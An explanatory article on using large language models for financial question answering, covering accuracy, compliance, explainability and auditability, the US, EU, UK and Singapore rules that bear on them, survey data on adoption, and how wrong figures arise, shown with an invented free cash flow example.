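# Financial question answering with large language models: accuracy, compliance, explainability and auditability in regulated work

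## What financial question answering is and what is asked of it

Financial question answering is the task of answering, in words, questions about companies, markets, accounts or financial rules, using sources such as company filings, tables, market data, account records and regulations. A filing is a report that a company must submit to a regulator. The best-known is Form 10-K, the annual report of companies listed in the United States. Analysts have long done this work by hand, finding the right table in a report and copying the numbers into a spreadsheet. Since late 2022, banks, brokers, insurers and investment firms have used large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, for a growing part of it.

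The people who ask differ in what they want to know and in where the answer has to come from.

| Who asks | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Investment analyst | What share of its revenue did this company turn into free cash flow? | The company's annual report |
| Financial adviser | Which of my clients hold more than a tenth of their savings in this fund? | Client account records and current prices |
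| Compliance officer | May we send this brochure to retail customers? | The regulator's rules and the firm's own policies |
| Customer | What is this fee on my March statement? | The customer's account and the bank's price list |

Questions also differ in how much reasoning they need. *AstuteRAG-FQA* (Alam, Zaman and Miraz, 2025), which proposes a question-answering system for finance, sorts questions into four levels. "Explicit facts" are stated in a database, such as the current prime lending rate for commercial loans. "Implicit facts" require the system to combine sources. To give the inflation rate in the country where a bank sees most demand for loans, for example, it must first identify that country from the bank's own portfolio. "Interpretable rationales" require applying a body of rules to a case, such as deciding whether a new derivatives product meets the standards of Basel III,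 the international framework for bank capital. "Hidden rationales", the top level, cover questions an expert would answer from experience and judgement, such as how wealthy clients should adjust their portfolios to market volatility.

### Models, retrieval and agents

A large language model is a program that generates text one short piece at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Its developer trains it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. A general-purpose model is trained for all uses, with no special attention to finance. The training text stops at some date, so it does not include last week's annual report. If asked for a figure from that report, the model may still produce one, because a sentence with a number in it is a likely continuation of the question. This is usually called hallucination, which means presenting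 as fact a statement that the sources do not support. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, warns in its 2026 guidance, *GenAI*, that such errors, including misread rules and inaccurate client or market data, can affect decisions.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the missing documents. The software splits the filings into passages and indexes them in advance. When a question arrives, it searches for the passages that look most relevant and gives them to the model with the question. The search can match words or compare numerical representations of meaning. Comparing meaning lets a question about capital expenditure also find a line headed "purchases of property, plant and equipment". Alam and colleagues combine both methods.

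An agent is a model that works in several steps and calls tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. To compare the margins of five companies, an agent can open five filings, fetch an exchange rate for the one company that reports in euros, and then do the arithmetic. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, documents, step limits and checks. When an agent takes more steps, there is more to trace afterwards, and FINRA lists the difficulty of tracing an agent's multi-step reasoning among the risks for its member firms.

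### One question from wording to answer

The example throughout is an invented company that reported operating cash flow of $1,240 million, capital expenditure of $310 million and revenue of $6,200 million for its last financial year. An analyst asks, "What was the company's free cash flow margin last year?" A system or a person answers this question in seven steps.

1. Interpret the question. "Last year" could mean the calendar year or the company's financial year. Free cash flow has no single official definition either. Here it is operating cash flow (the cash that the ordinary business brings in) minus capital expenditure (the cash that goes into buildings, equipment and similar assets).
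2. Find the source. The cash flow statement in the annual report contains two of the figures and the income statement contains the third. A press summary or an older report may give different numbers.
3. Read the figures, from the column for the right year and in the right unit: 1,240, 310 and 6,200, all in millions of dollars.
4. Choose the formula: operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, divided by revenue.
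5. Calculate. 1,240 − 310 = 930, and 930 / 6,200 = 0.15.
6. Write the answer: a free cash flow margin of 15.0% for the last financial year, ideally with the definition and the place in the filing.
7. Record the question, the passages, the calculation, the version of the model and the time.

A mistake at any step carries through to the final answer. If the formula leaves out capital expenditure, the result is 1,240 / 6,200, or 20.0%, which looks as plausible as the correct 15.0%. An analyst who sees only the final sentence cannot tell which is right. A model without tools does the reading, formula and arithmetic in one stretch of text. An agent can pass the division to a calculator, but the calculator does not correct wrong inputs.

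### Four requirements

An answer is accurate if it matches the correct figure or fact within a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, 14.9% passes in the example and 20.0% fails. This definition suits factual questions better than questions that call for judgement, which may have no correct figure to compare with. Alam and colleagues scored factual answers by exact match, but for the two harder levels they had three expert annotators grade the chain of reasoning against a rubric. "Accuracy" on a question about portfolio strategy therefore means that experts approved of the reasoning.

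Compliance means that the answer, and the way the firm gives it, follow the rules that bind the firm. Suppose the invented company has not yet published its results, and the system takes the three figures from a draft held by a bank's corporate advisers. The answer of 15.0% is accurate, but passing it to one of the bank's traders could still break the law on inside information. The same sentence, taken from the published report a month later, would not raise this problem, so nobody can judge compliance from the text of the answer alone.

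Explainability is the ability to show a person why the system gave an answer. If a system answers "20.0%, because operating cash flow was 1,240 and revenue was 6,200", the explanation is clear but the answer is wrong. The explanation is still useful, because an analyst who reads it can see that capital expenditure is missing. It is useful in this way only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. A system could also reach 20.0% one way and then add a persuasive justification that played no part in the calculation.

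Auditability is the ability of an independent person to reconstruct later how an answer was produced. If an adviser receives only "15.0%" while the firm logs the question, the passages, the model version and the calculation, an auditor can rebuild the answer a year later, but the adviser has no explanation and does not know which definition of free cash flow was used. Conversely, an adviser may see a full and correct derivation in a chat window, but the firm has no record of it once the adviser closes the window. FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. Such a log is a start on auditability, but it does not ensure that the answers are correct.

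A firm needs to check accuracy, compliance, explainability and auditability separately. Comparing answers with published figures will not reveal that one came from a leaked draft, and a perfect log can record a calculation that used the wrong formula.

### The claim that all four are mandatory

In their review of earlier work, Alam and colleagues write that accuracy, regulatory compliance, explainability and auditability are "mandatory in high-stakes workflows". They add that general-purpose models can produce plausible content that is incorrect or non-compliant, whereas finance-trained models do better by drawing on proprietary market data. Many technical papers open with similar claims, so the support for them here is worth examining.

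Alam and colleagues cite five works for the word "mandatory", none of which is a statute, a regulator's rule or supervisory guidance. Three of them cover automating regulatory compliance with language models, evaluating RAG on questions about financial reports, and explainable AI in auditing. The other two are less relevant. TaBERT is a method for training a model on text and tables together, which helps a system read a balance sheet but doesn't address what a firm must do, and the fifth work is about sharing patient data privately in telehealth. The paper does cite binding law elsewhere, namely the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but only in connection with privacy. The claim may still be right, but these citations don't establish it, and checking it would require reading the rules themselves.

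The sentence about general-purpose models has even less support. Its only citation is to BloombergGPT, a model that the data company Bloomberg trained partly on its own financial data, and this supports the contrast with specialised models. Alam and colleagues give no figure there for how often a general-purpose model goes wrong. They claim only that such models "can" produce bad content, which is also true of human analysts. The stronger reading, that general-purpose models cannot meet the requirements, would need error rates for particular models on particular tasks.

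Their own system fits poorly with the stronger reading. It generates answers with GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, alongside the smaller T5-Large. Around these they built retrieval, prompts that vary with the difficulty of the question, fine-tuning on banking regulations, and compliance filters. They report gains of 23% in accuracy and 18% in compliance over baselines that were also RAG systems. If those gains hold, they are evidence that careful engineering around a model helps, but they provide little evidence about whether the model itself must be a financial one.

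Their system scored 92.4% on compliance, measured against benchmarks built from anonymised institutional policies and redaction standards. Its checks filter out sources that breach privacy law and search the finished text for patterns that suggest a violation. These checks can catch an account number in a reply, but they would probably miss the trader who receives 15.0% from an unpublished draft, because the sentence contains nothing forbidden. Alam and colleagues concede that full auditability still relies on expert evaluation, which may not meet every regulator's standard.

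FINRA similarly warns that general-purpose agents may lack the domain knowledge to carry out complex, industry-specific tasks consistently. It presents this as a risk for firms to consider and does not measure it.

### How far firms use such systems

The available surveys do not count financial question answering as a separate category, so its prevalence has to be estimated from related categories. The closest is "Summarization and Information Extraction", which FINRA's guidance lists as the top use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) among its member firms. This category covers condensing long documents and pulling specific facts out of them, which includes extracting the three figures from the annual report. FINRA gives the ranking without percentages.

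An earlier and much smaller source is a workshop that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, held in June 2024 with two research bodies, the Institut Louis Bachelier in France and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance* (Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, June 2025) reports the results. Of 32 people who answered, 85% said that their organisation already used large language models (the shares in the accompanying chart add up to 84%, or 27 people). Most of these organisations used another company's model without modification. The 38 participants were invited experts, including regulators, academics and staff of financial firms, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole industry. The answers about what the models are used for are more useful. Participants most often named summarising and managing documents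 as the promising opportunity, followed by research before an investment decision. Only 3 of 20 said that models were already in use for public communication and customer service, although 14 of the 20 expected to start within two years.

Two surveys from 2026 are larger. One, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covered 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 71% were adopting generative AI and 52% were adopting agents, though more than half of the agent users were still at the pilot stage. For data and knowledge management, 69% of firms were at least piloting AI, and 74% were doing so for customer support. The researchers warn that participation was voluntary, that the answers were self-reported, and that small firms are over-represented. More than a third of the sample had fewer than about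 50 employees.

The Cambridge study also found that about 63% of firms run internal workflows on foundation models from outside suppliers, and that OpenAI was the most common supplier, at 76%. The industry is therefore building on general-purpose models, regardless of the findings in the literature. Of the firms, 70% named hallucinations and unreliable outputs as a top risk, but only 37% were concerned about opaque models as an operational risk, and half had adopted methods for explaining them. Among the 130 regulators in the study, 79% rated explainability critical or important to their objectives.

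The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. Two years earlier, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms used AI and foundation models accounted for 17% of use cases. The regulators caution against direct comparison because the respondents and the scope changed. Generative AI and foundation models are also not identical categories, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a shift.

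Of the 105 firms that completed the full British questionnaire, 80% used agents and the same share used them to support human decisions, but only 2% let them act with broad autonomy. Automated customer communication stood at 16%, far below Cambridge's 74% for customer support, mostly because the Cambridge figure includes pilots and every kind of AI, in a sample with more fintechs than traditional institutions. In both surveys, most question answering stays inside the firm, with an employee between the system and the customer. How well firms equip that employee is less certain. Of the 105 firms, 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems or periodic reviews.

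## Which rules require accuracy, explanation and records, and whom they bind

Most British firms report having AI policies, but a firm sets these rules for itself. A policy can require a human check of every figure or a log of every prompt, and the firm can change it. Alam and colleagues use the word "mandatory", which implies a stronger requirement that comes from outside the firm and has consequences for firms that ignore it.

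### Law, guidance and a firm's own policy

Binding law consists of statutes, the regulations that agencies make under them, and the rules that bodies such as FINRA enforce against their members. A breach alone can justify a fine or a ban. Supervisory guidance describes what a regulator considers good practice. The US federal bank regulators state in their own regulations that guidance does not have the force of law and that they do not bring enforcement actions over it. A firm's own policy binds its employees through their contracts, and its suppliers if their contracts include it.

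In practice, banks have often treated guidance as if it were law, because the body that writes it also sends the examiners. A firm's own policy can also become enforceable indirectly. FINRA's Rule 3110 obliges a broker to maintain and enforce written supervisory procedures. If those procedures require an employee to check each AI answer and nobody does, the broker may be in breach of a binding rule even though no regulator asked for the check.

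Most binding rules govern what a firm does with an answer, whether software or staff produced it. They include rules on what a firm may tell customers, giving reasons for refusing credit, and keeping records. An analyst who mistakenly writes 20.0% instead of 15.0% in a private working note has probably broken no law. If the bank publishes that figure in research for clients, several rules apply.

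### US banks: the guidance of April 2026

Model risk is the risk of loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. From April 2011 the standard American guidance on it was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in parallel. On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

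SR 26-2 covers a narrower class of models than its predecessor, SR 11-7. It defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A system that estimates a borrower's probability of default fits this definition. The calculation of the invented company's free cash flow margin, 930 / 6,200, does not, because the agencies exclude simple arithmetic such as spreadsheet calculations. SR 11-7 also required quantitative output, so a tool that answered "15.0%" might have qualified, but one that answered "No, you may not send this brochure" would have fitted poorly.

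The care a model needs depends on its materiality, which consists of exposure and purpose. Exposure is the weight of the model's output in business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio that depends on the model. The agencies generally rate models as riskier if their purpose is to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. Complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data add to a model's inherent risk, which is separate from materiality. If a bank uses a very complex model for something trivial, it could simply list the model, monitor its performance and watch for a change in its use. The agencies also warn that a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if someone misuses it.

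"Effective challenge" is the agencies' term for critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them corrected. For a tool that answers questions about filings, the challenger might be an accountant who did not help build it and can stop its launch.

Validation is the more formal testing, which normally comes before first use. It has three components.

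- Conceptual soundness concerns the design, including its assumptions and its choice of data. Where a reviewer cannot easily assess the theory behind a model, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models.
- Outcomes analysis compares outputs with what happened in the world, such as predicted defaults with actual ones.
- Ongoing monitoring tracks whether performance holds up as products, clients, data or markets change.

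A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. The agencies set no accuracy threshold here and refer instead to the bank's own performance thresholds.

SR 26-2 also says little about records. It states that adequate documentation helps a bank keep operating and track recommendations, responses and exceptions. This documentation covers the model. An auditor who wants to know why the tool answered 20.0% on a particular day needs a record of that answer, which SR 26-2 does not call for.

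Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the new text with the old one, SR 11-7. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year and gave boards specific duties, including an annual review of the bank's model policies. The 2026 text sets no fixed interval for validation and replaces the board's duties with a general remark about clear roles. It is also less demanding about vendor models. SR 11-7 called for banks to obtain developmental evidence from the vendor and plan for disruption of its service, whereas the new text calls for them to understand the vendor's model and monitor its results.

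That last change matters for question answering because the Cambridge survey found that most firms run internal workflows on outside suppliers' foundation models. Separate guidance on suppliers may follow. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a consultation that four federal agencies opened in September 2026.

In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, though, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on any tool that the guidance does not cover. The guidance can apply to only part of a product. If a chat tool reports a borrower's probability of default from the bank's credit model, the guidance covers the credit model but not the language model that puts the number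 into a sentence.

Even where the guidance applies, the agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Their one reservation, in footnote 1, is that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. In US banking law, an unsafe or unsound practice is roughly conduct that departs from prudent banking and exposes the bank to abnormal loss.

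So a paper that still cites SR 11-7 as the reason a bank must validate and document its language model relies on a withdrawn letter. The successor excludes such models and would not bind the bank even if it covered them. SR 11-7 was also formally non-binding, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, but its repeated references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it.

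### The examiners' framework of November 2026

The OCC returned to the subject on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. Following an executive order of September 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law had previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers even a chatbot that explains bank fees. In a footnote, the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the others.

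The framework has sixteen components in six pillars, and two of the components appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | Subject | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Actions that the system may carry out | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | Consequences of an unfit output or action | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human review and monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
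| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human review and monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

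Controls could tighten as the possible consequences grow. A bank may classify its uses of AI by how serious a failure would be, how much it lets the system act on its own and how closely people supervise it. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. On this approach, a tool that reads filings for an analyst would rank low, but it would rank higher if its answers went straight to customers or triggered trades.

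The OCC framework has no separate component for accuracy, but covers it through testing and performance monitoring. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is, and monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Monitoring rare events is sensible for question answering, because a tool that gives 98% correct answers can still do damage if the remaining 2% include a wrong figure in a large loan decision.

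The framework states that AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged and could help the bank meet them. It also states that AI's complexity, opacity, speed and capacity to act may make it harder to work out how a requirement applies, explain an outcome or notice a breach. The factors for classifying a system's risk include explainability, reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and the effect on customers.

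Several components besides "documentation and auditability" cover records. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what the system is and is not for, who may invoke it, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. Under data governance, a bank may also consider the data the system creates as it runs, including prompts, outputs and logs. These provisions come closer than SR 26-2 to a record of individual answers, but they are all worded as things a bank "may" do.

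The OCC's framework for examiners creates no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. Morrison Foerster nevertheless recommends that banks use the framework to see what examiners may consider.

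### Relief or gap

American commentators disagree about what April's exclusion of generative AI from the new guidance did for banks, and some regard it as relief. RiskTemplate (2026), a seller of compliance templates, says examiners used SR 11-7 as a checklist and issued formal criticisms over missing validation documents or too little testing against rival models. In its view, the new guidance removes that basis for criticism, at least explicitly. Sullivan & Cromwell also expect the revision to reduce the compliance burden. Both arguments concern the guidance as a whole, so they support the relief reading of the exclusion only indirectly.

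Others think general duties have to fill the gap left by the exclusion. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* combines the two views, arguing that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not suit language models but that it is dangerous to have put nothing in its place. Examiners, it says, will still ask banks, on safety and soundness grounds, how they monitor, test and challenge their generative AI. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued in June that banks must address the risks whether or not guidance exists. Sullivan & Cromwell, who describe a lighter burden, also say that generative AI remains subject to the risk management expectations that apply to banks in general. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is less worried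 about the missing rules because he thinks examiners already have tools to make sure that these systems operate safely.

The American Banker commentary also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This is limited evidence that SR 11-7 is binding, because the Act, which requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, defines "rule" broadly enough to include non-binding policy statements.

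The legal texts favour the second reading, since nothing in footnote 3 exempts a bank from the duty to operate safely. It is less clear how much that duty achieves. A prohibition on unsafe practices lets a regulator act against a bank whose faulty answers threaten serious losses, but it does not set an error rate for developers to meet or specify what they must log.

Regulators have also narrowed the supervision through which the duty applies to banks. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The agencies contrasted such risks with "process and documentation concerns", according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. A missing log of AI answers is almost by definition a documentation concern, so at a bank that either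 agency supervises it is now less likely to draw formal criticism unless it is connected with a material financial risk.

The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap the higher bar for examiners' criticism of banks because of AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). In September 2026, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had kept agentic AI out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

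By mid-2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in routine examinations, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites a Reuters report with three unnamed sources. The agencies had not mandated specific practices and treated the conversations mainly as fact-finding. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guide. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the guide, which their umbrella group published in September and which contains questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners.

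### US brokers

FINRA is a private body, but its rules bind the brokerage firms that belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. FINRA considers its rules technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. It says generative AI can affect supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing. Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to its business. If a firm uses a language model to screen its advisers' emails for forbidden promises, the model is part of that system, and FINRA suggests that the firm's procedures may consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy.

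The generative AI section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, also lists practices that firms "may want to consider". These include formal review and approval before a tool is used, involving both business and technology experts; comprehensive documentation; robust testing for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy; and continued human checks on outputs. For agents, FINRA adds monitoring which systems and data they can reach, tracking their actions and decisions, and limiting what they may do.

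Nothing on FINRA's list is compulsory, but it might still matter after something has gone wrong. People argue in hindsight about whether supervision was "reasonably designed", and a broker that had ignored every suggestion on the list would have a harder time arguing that its supervision was reasonable. FINRA publishes a new report each year, so the list is likely to change.

### The European Union

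The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to what the technical literature means by "mandatory". It imposes legal duties on accuracy, human oversight, transparency and logging, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, but finance as such is not a high-risk category.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, two of which are specific to finance. One is judging the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, as opposed to companies) or establishing their credit score, with an exception for detecting fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for natural persons in life and health insurance. The list therefore does not cover systems that rate a company's bonds, price motor insurance, or tell an analyst a listed company's free cash flow margin.

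Harder cases arise when question answering informs a decision about a person. Suppose a loan officer asks a system, "Does this applicant's income cover the repayments?", and the system answers from the applicant's bank statements. If the supplier intends the system for judging creditworthiness, it falls within Annex III. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption excludes systems that profile people, and the loan officer's tool very probably does so, because profiling means evaluating aspects of a person's life, such as their economic situation, by automated processing of their data.

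A bank can also move a tool into the high-risk class by changing its use. If it uses a general-purpose system to score individuals' credit, Article 25 makes the bank the "provider", with the duties that would otherwise fall on the developer.

- Article 12, on records: the system must be able to log events automatically over its lifetime.
- Article 13, on transparency: the firm that uses the system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must receive instructions that include the system's level of accuracy.
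- Article 14, on human oversight: people must be able to understand the system's limits, to disregard or override its output, and to stop it.
- Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no numerical threshold. The level depends on the system's purpose, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. Article 13 is narrower than full explainability because it concerns whether the user can interpret the output, not whether an explanation reflects what actually produced the answer. Banks and insurers can keep the required logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under financial services law, which avoids some duplication.

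The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the date for the uses in Annex III is now 2 December 2027. Papers written before the change still give August 2026, so readers who rely on them will wrongly conclude that the high-risk duties already apply. Under a lighter duty, separate from the high-risk regime, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

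### The United Kingdom and Singapore

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. The main ones are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the regime that makes named senior managers personally accountable for their areas. Both are binding whether a person or a program wrote the answer.

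The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, has guidance that resembles the old SR 11-7. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024. The statement's five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and mitigating model risk. It applies to banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements.

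The UK statement's definition of a model is much wider than that in SR 26-2. It covers qualitative as well as quantitative output and does not exclude generative AI. A language model that answers a compliance officer's question in words could therefore count as a model in London, while the equivalent tool in New York remains outside the American guidance. The statement sets expectations rather than rules, but unlike the American guidance, it contains no assurance that firms will not be criticised for departing from it.

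The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, published voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, with generative AI and agents in scope. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. They would then apply controls in proportion to these ratings, including controls on data, explainability, human oversight, testing and monitoring. Firms would have twelve months to adapt after the final version is published. Breaking a guideline is not an offence in Singapore, but the regulator may consider how well a firm follows it when assessing the firm's risk. This gives the guidelines more weight than SR 26-2 has by its own terms.

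### The instruments compared

The EU's high-risk regime is the only binding law that requires AI systems to have accuracy, interpretable output and logging, and it does not cover a tool that answers questions about company filings. The binding duties for such a tool come from the general rules on how the firm uses the answers, and the rest is guidance or the firm's own choice.

| Instrument and whom it addresses | Accuracy | Compliance | Explainability | Auditability | Legal force | Date |
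|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12–15: high-risk systems | "Appropriate" level, which the provider declares | Fines for breach of the Act's own duties | Output that the user can interpret | Automatic logs of events | Binding law | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| SR 26-2: US banks, mainly above $30 billion; not generative or agentic AI | Validation against the bank's own thresholds | Existing law applies | Interpretability measures as one option | Documentation of the model | Guidance without enforceable standards | 17 April 2026 |
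| OCC Bulletin 2026-54: OCC examiners | Testing and performance monitoring | Legal duties stay the same | A factor in risk classification | A component on documentation and auditability | Aid for examiners, no expectations for banks | 4 November 2026 |
| FINRA Rule 3110: US brokers | Only as part of reasonable supervision | Supervision of the firm's business | No specific duty | Written supervisory procedures | Binding on members | December 2014 |
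| FINRA's generative AI practices: US brokers | Testing and human checks | Monitoring for compliant behaviour | Difficulty of explaining agents listed as a risk | Logs of prompts, outputs and model versions | Suggestions | 2026 report |
| PRA SS1/23: UK banks with approved internal capital models | Independent validation | Existing law applies | A consideration in rating complexity | Model inventory and documentation | Supervisory expectations | 17 May 2024 |
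| Singapore's proposed guidelines: all financial institutions | Evaluation and testing | Existing law applies | Explainability controls | Inventory of AI systems | Guidelines that can affect a firm's risk assessment | Twelve months after the final version |
| A firm's own policy: its staff and, by contract, its suppliers | The firm decides | The firm decides how to meet the law | The firm decides, within the law | The firm decides, above the legal minimum | Contractual; regulators may hold the firm to it | The firm decides |

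## How wrong figures get into answers, and how often

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US guidance on model risk sets a numerical threshold for accuracy, so each firm has to decide what error rate to accept. To do that, it needs to know where wrong figures come from and how researchers count them.

Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), researchers at the company Rogo and at OpenAI, built BigFinanceBench, a test of 928 research tasks. They score each answer on the choices a second analyst would want to check: the source, period, accounting definition, assumptions and calculation. A system makes these choices in roughly that order, and each has typical errors.

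### Errors between the filing and the answer

The invented company's free cash flow margin can illustrate each error, given a few more figures. Its revenue in the previous year was $5,900 million. It spent $450 million on investments of all kinds, including the $310 million of capital expenditure, and paid $62 million on leases. Two years earlier it had reported operating cash flow of $1,010 million, capital expenditure of $290 million and revenue of $5,500 million.

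| What went wrong | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1,240 − 310) / 6,200 | 15.0% |
| Wrong period: the previous year's revenue | 930 / 5,900 | 15.8% |
| Wrong cell: all investments in place of capital expenditure | (1,240 − 450) / 6,200 | 12.7% |
| Wrong scale: capital expenditure in billions, the rest in millions | (1,240 − 0.31) / 6,200 | 20.0% |
| Another convention: lease payments also deducted | (1,240 − 310 − 62) / 6,200 | 14.0% |
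| Arithmetic: inputs rounded too early | (1.2 − 0.3) / 6.2 | 14.5% |
| Outdated memory: figures from two years earlier | (1,010 − 290) / 5,500 | 13.1% |

The wrong margins all look plausible, and a reader can't identify the cause of the error from the number alone. The scale error, for example, gives 20.0%, the same result as leaving out capital expenditure.

The first kind of error is taking a figure from the wrong document or period, which can happen when a question uses an ambiguous phrase such as "last year". Vals AI, a company that tests AI models on professional work, had such phrases in its benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. According to its *Finance Agent v1.1*, it rewrote many of the questions in early 2026, replacing phrases such as "current year" with dates such as "April 2025". This makes scores more reliable, but analysts still ask about "last year",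 and a system that does well on the rewritten questions may do worse on theirs. Two genuine filings can also give different figures for the same year. A company that sells a division often restates earlier years without that division's revenue, so its 2024 and 2025 reports may differ on revenue for 2024.

Even in the right document, the system can read the wrong table cell. Vals AI's *CorpFin* tests models on credit agreements, loan contracts that often run to more than 200 pages. In one question, the model must find the highest debt ratio at which a borrower may make unlimited investments and "restricted payments", such as dividends. The answer is 3.25 to 1.00. Vals AI explains that a long document can contain several tables related to such a question, only one of which has the right figure. It adds that text extracted from PDF files is difficult because models must handle special characters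 and tables. When software flattens a table into plain text, a figure can become separated from its column heading.

Scale errors have a similar origin. A filing usually gives the unit once, in a heading such as "in millions, except per share amounts". Retrieval software that splits the filing into passages can separate the heading from a row of figures, so the model has to guess the unit. If it makes the same mistake with all three inputs, the margin is still 15.0%, because the unit cancels in the division. The answer is wrong only where it states an amount, such as a free cash flow of $930,000 instead of $930 million.

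Differences in convention are harder to classify as errors. Some analysts deduct lease payments from free cash flow because leasing a building is an alternative to buying one. Both 15.0% and 14.0% are therefore defensible, and the reader needs to know which definition the system used. If a system compares companies but deducts leases for only some of them, a difference of one percentage point can change the order of companies with similar margins. Measures that companies define themselves cause the same problem. One Vals AI question is about the "adjusted EBITDA" of the insurer Lemonade. EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and "adjusted" means that the company has left out further items of its choice.

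Giving an agent a calculator does not eliminate arithmetic errors, once the obvious weakness of language models. For example, rounding the inputs to the nearest $100 million before dividing can change a result from 15.0% to 14.5%. Vals AI therefore tells models not to round intermediate results.

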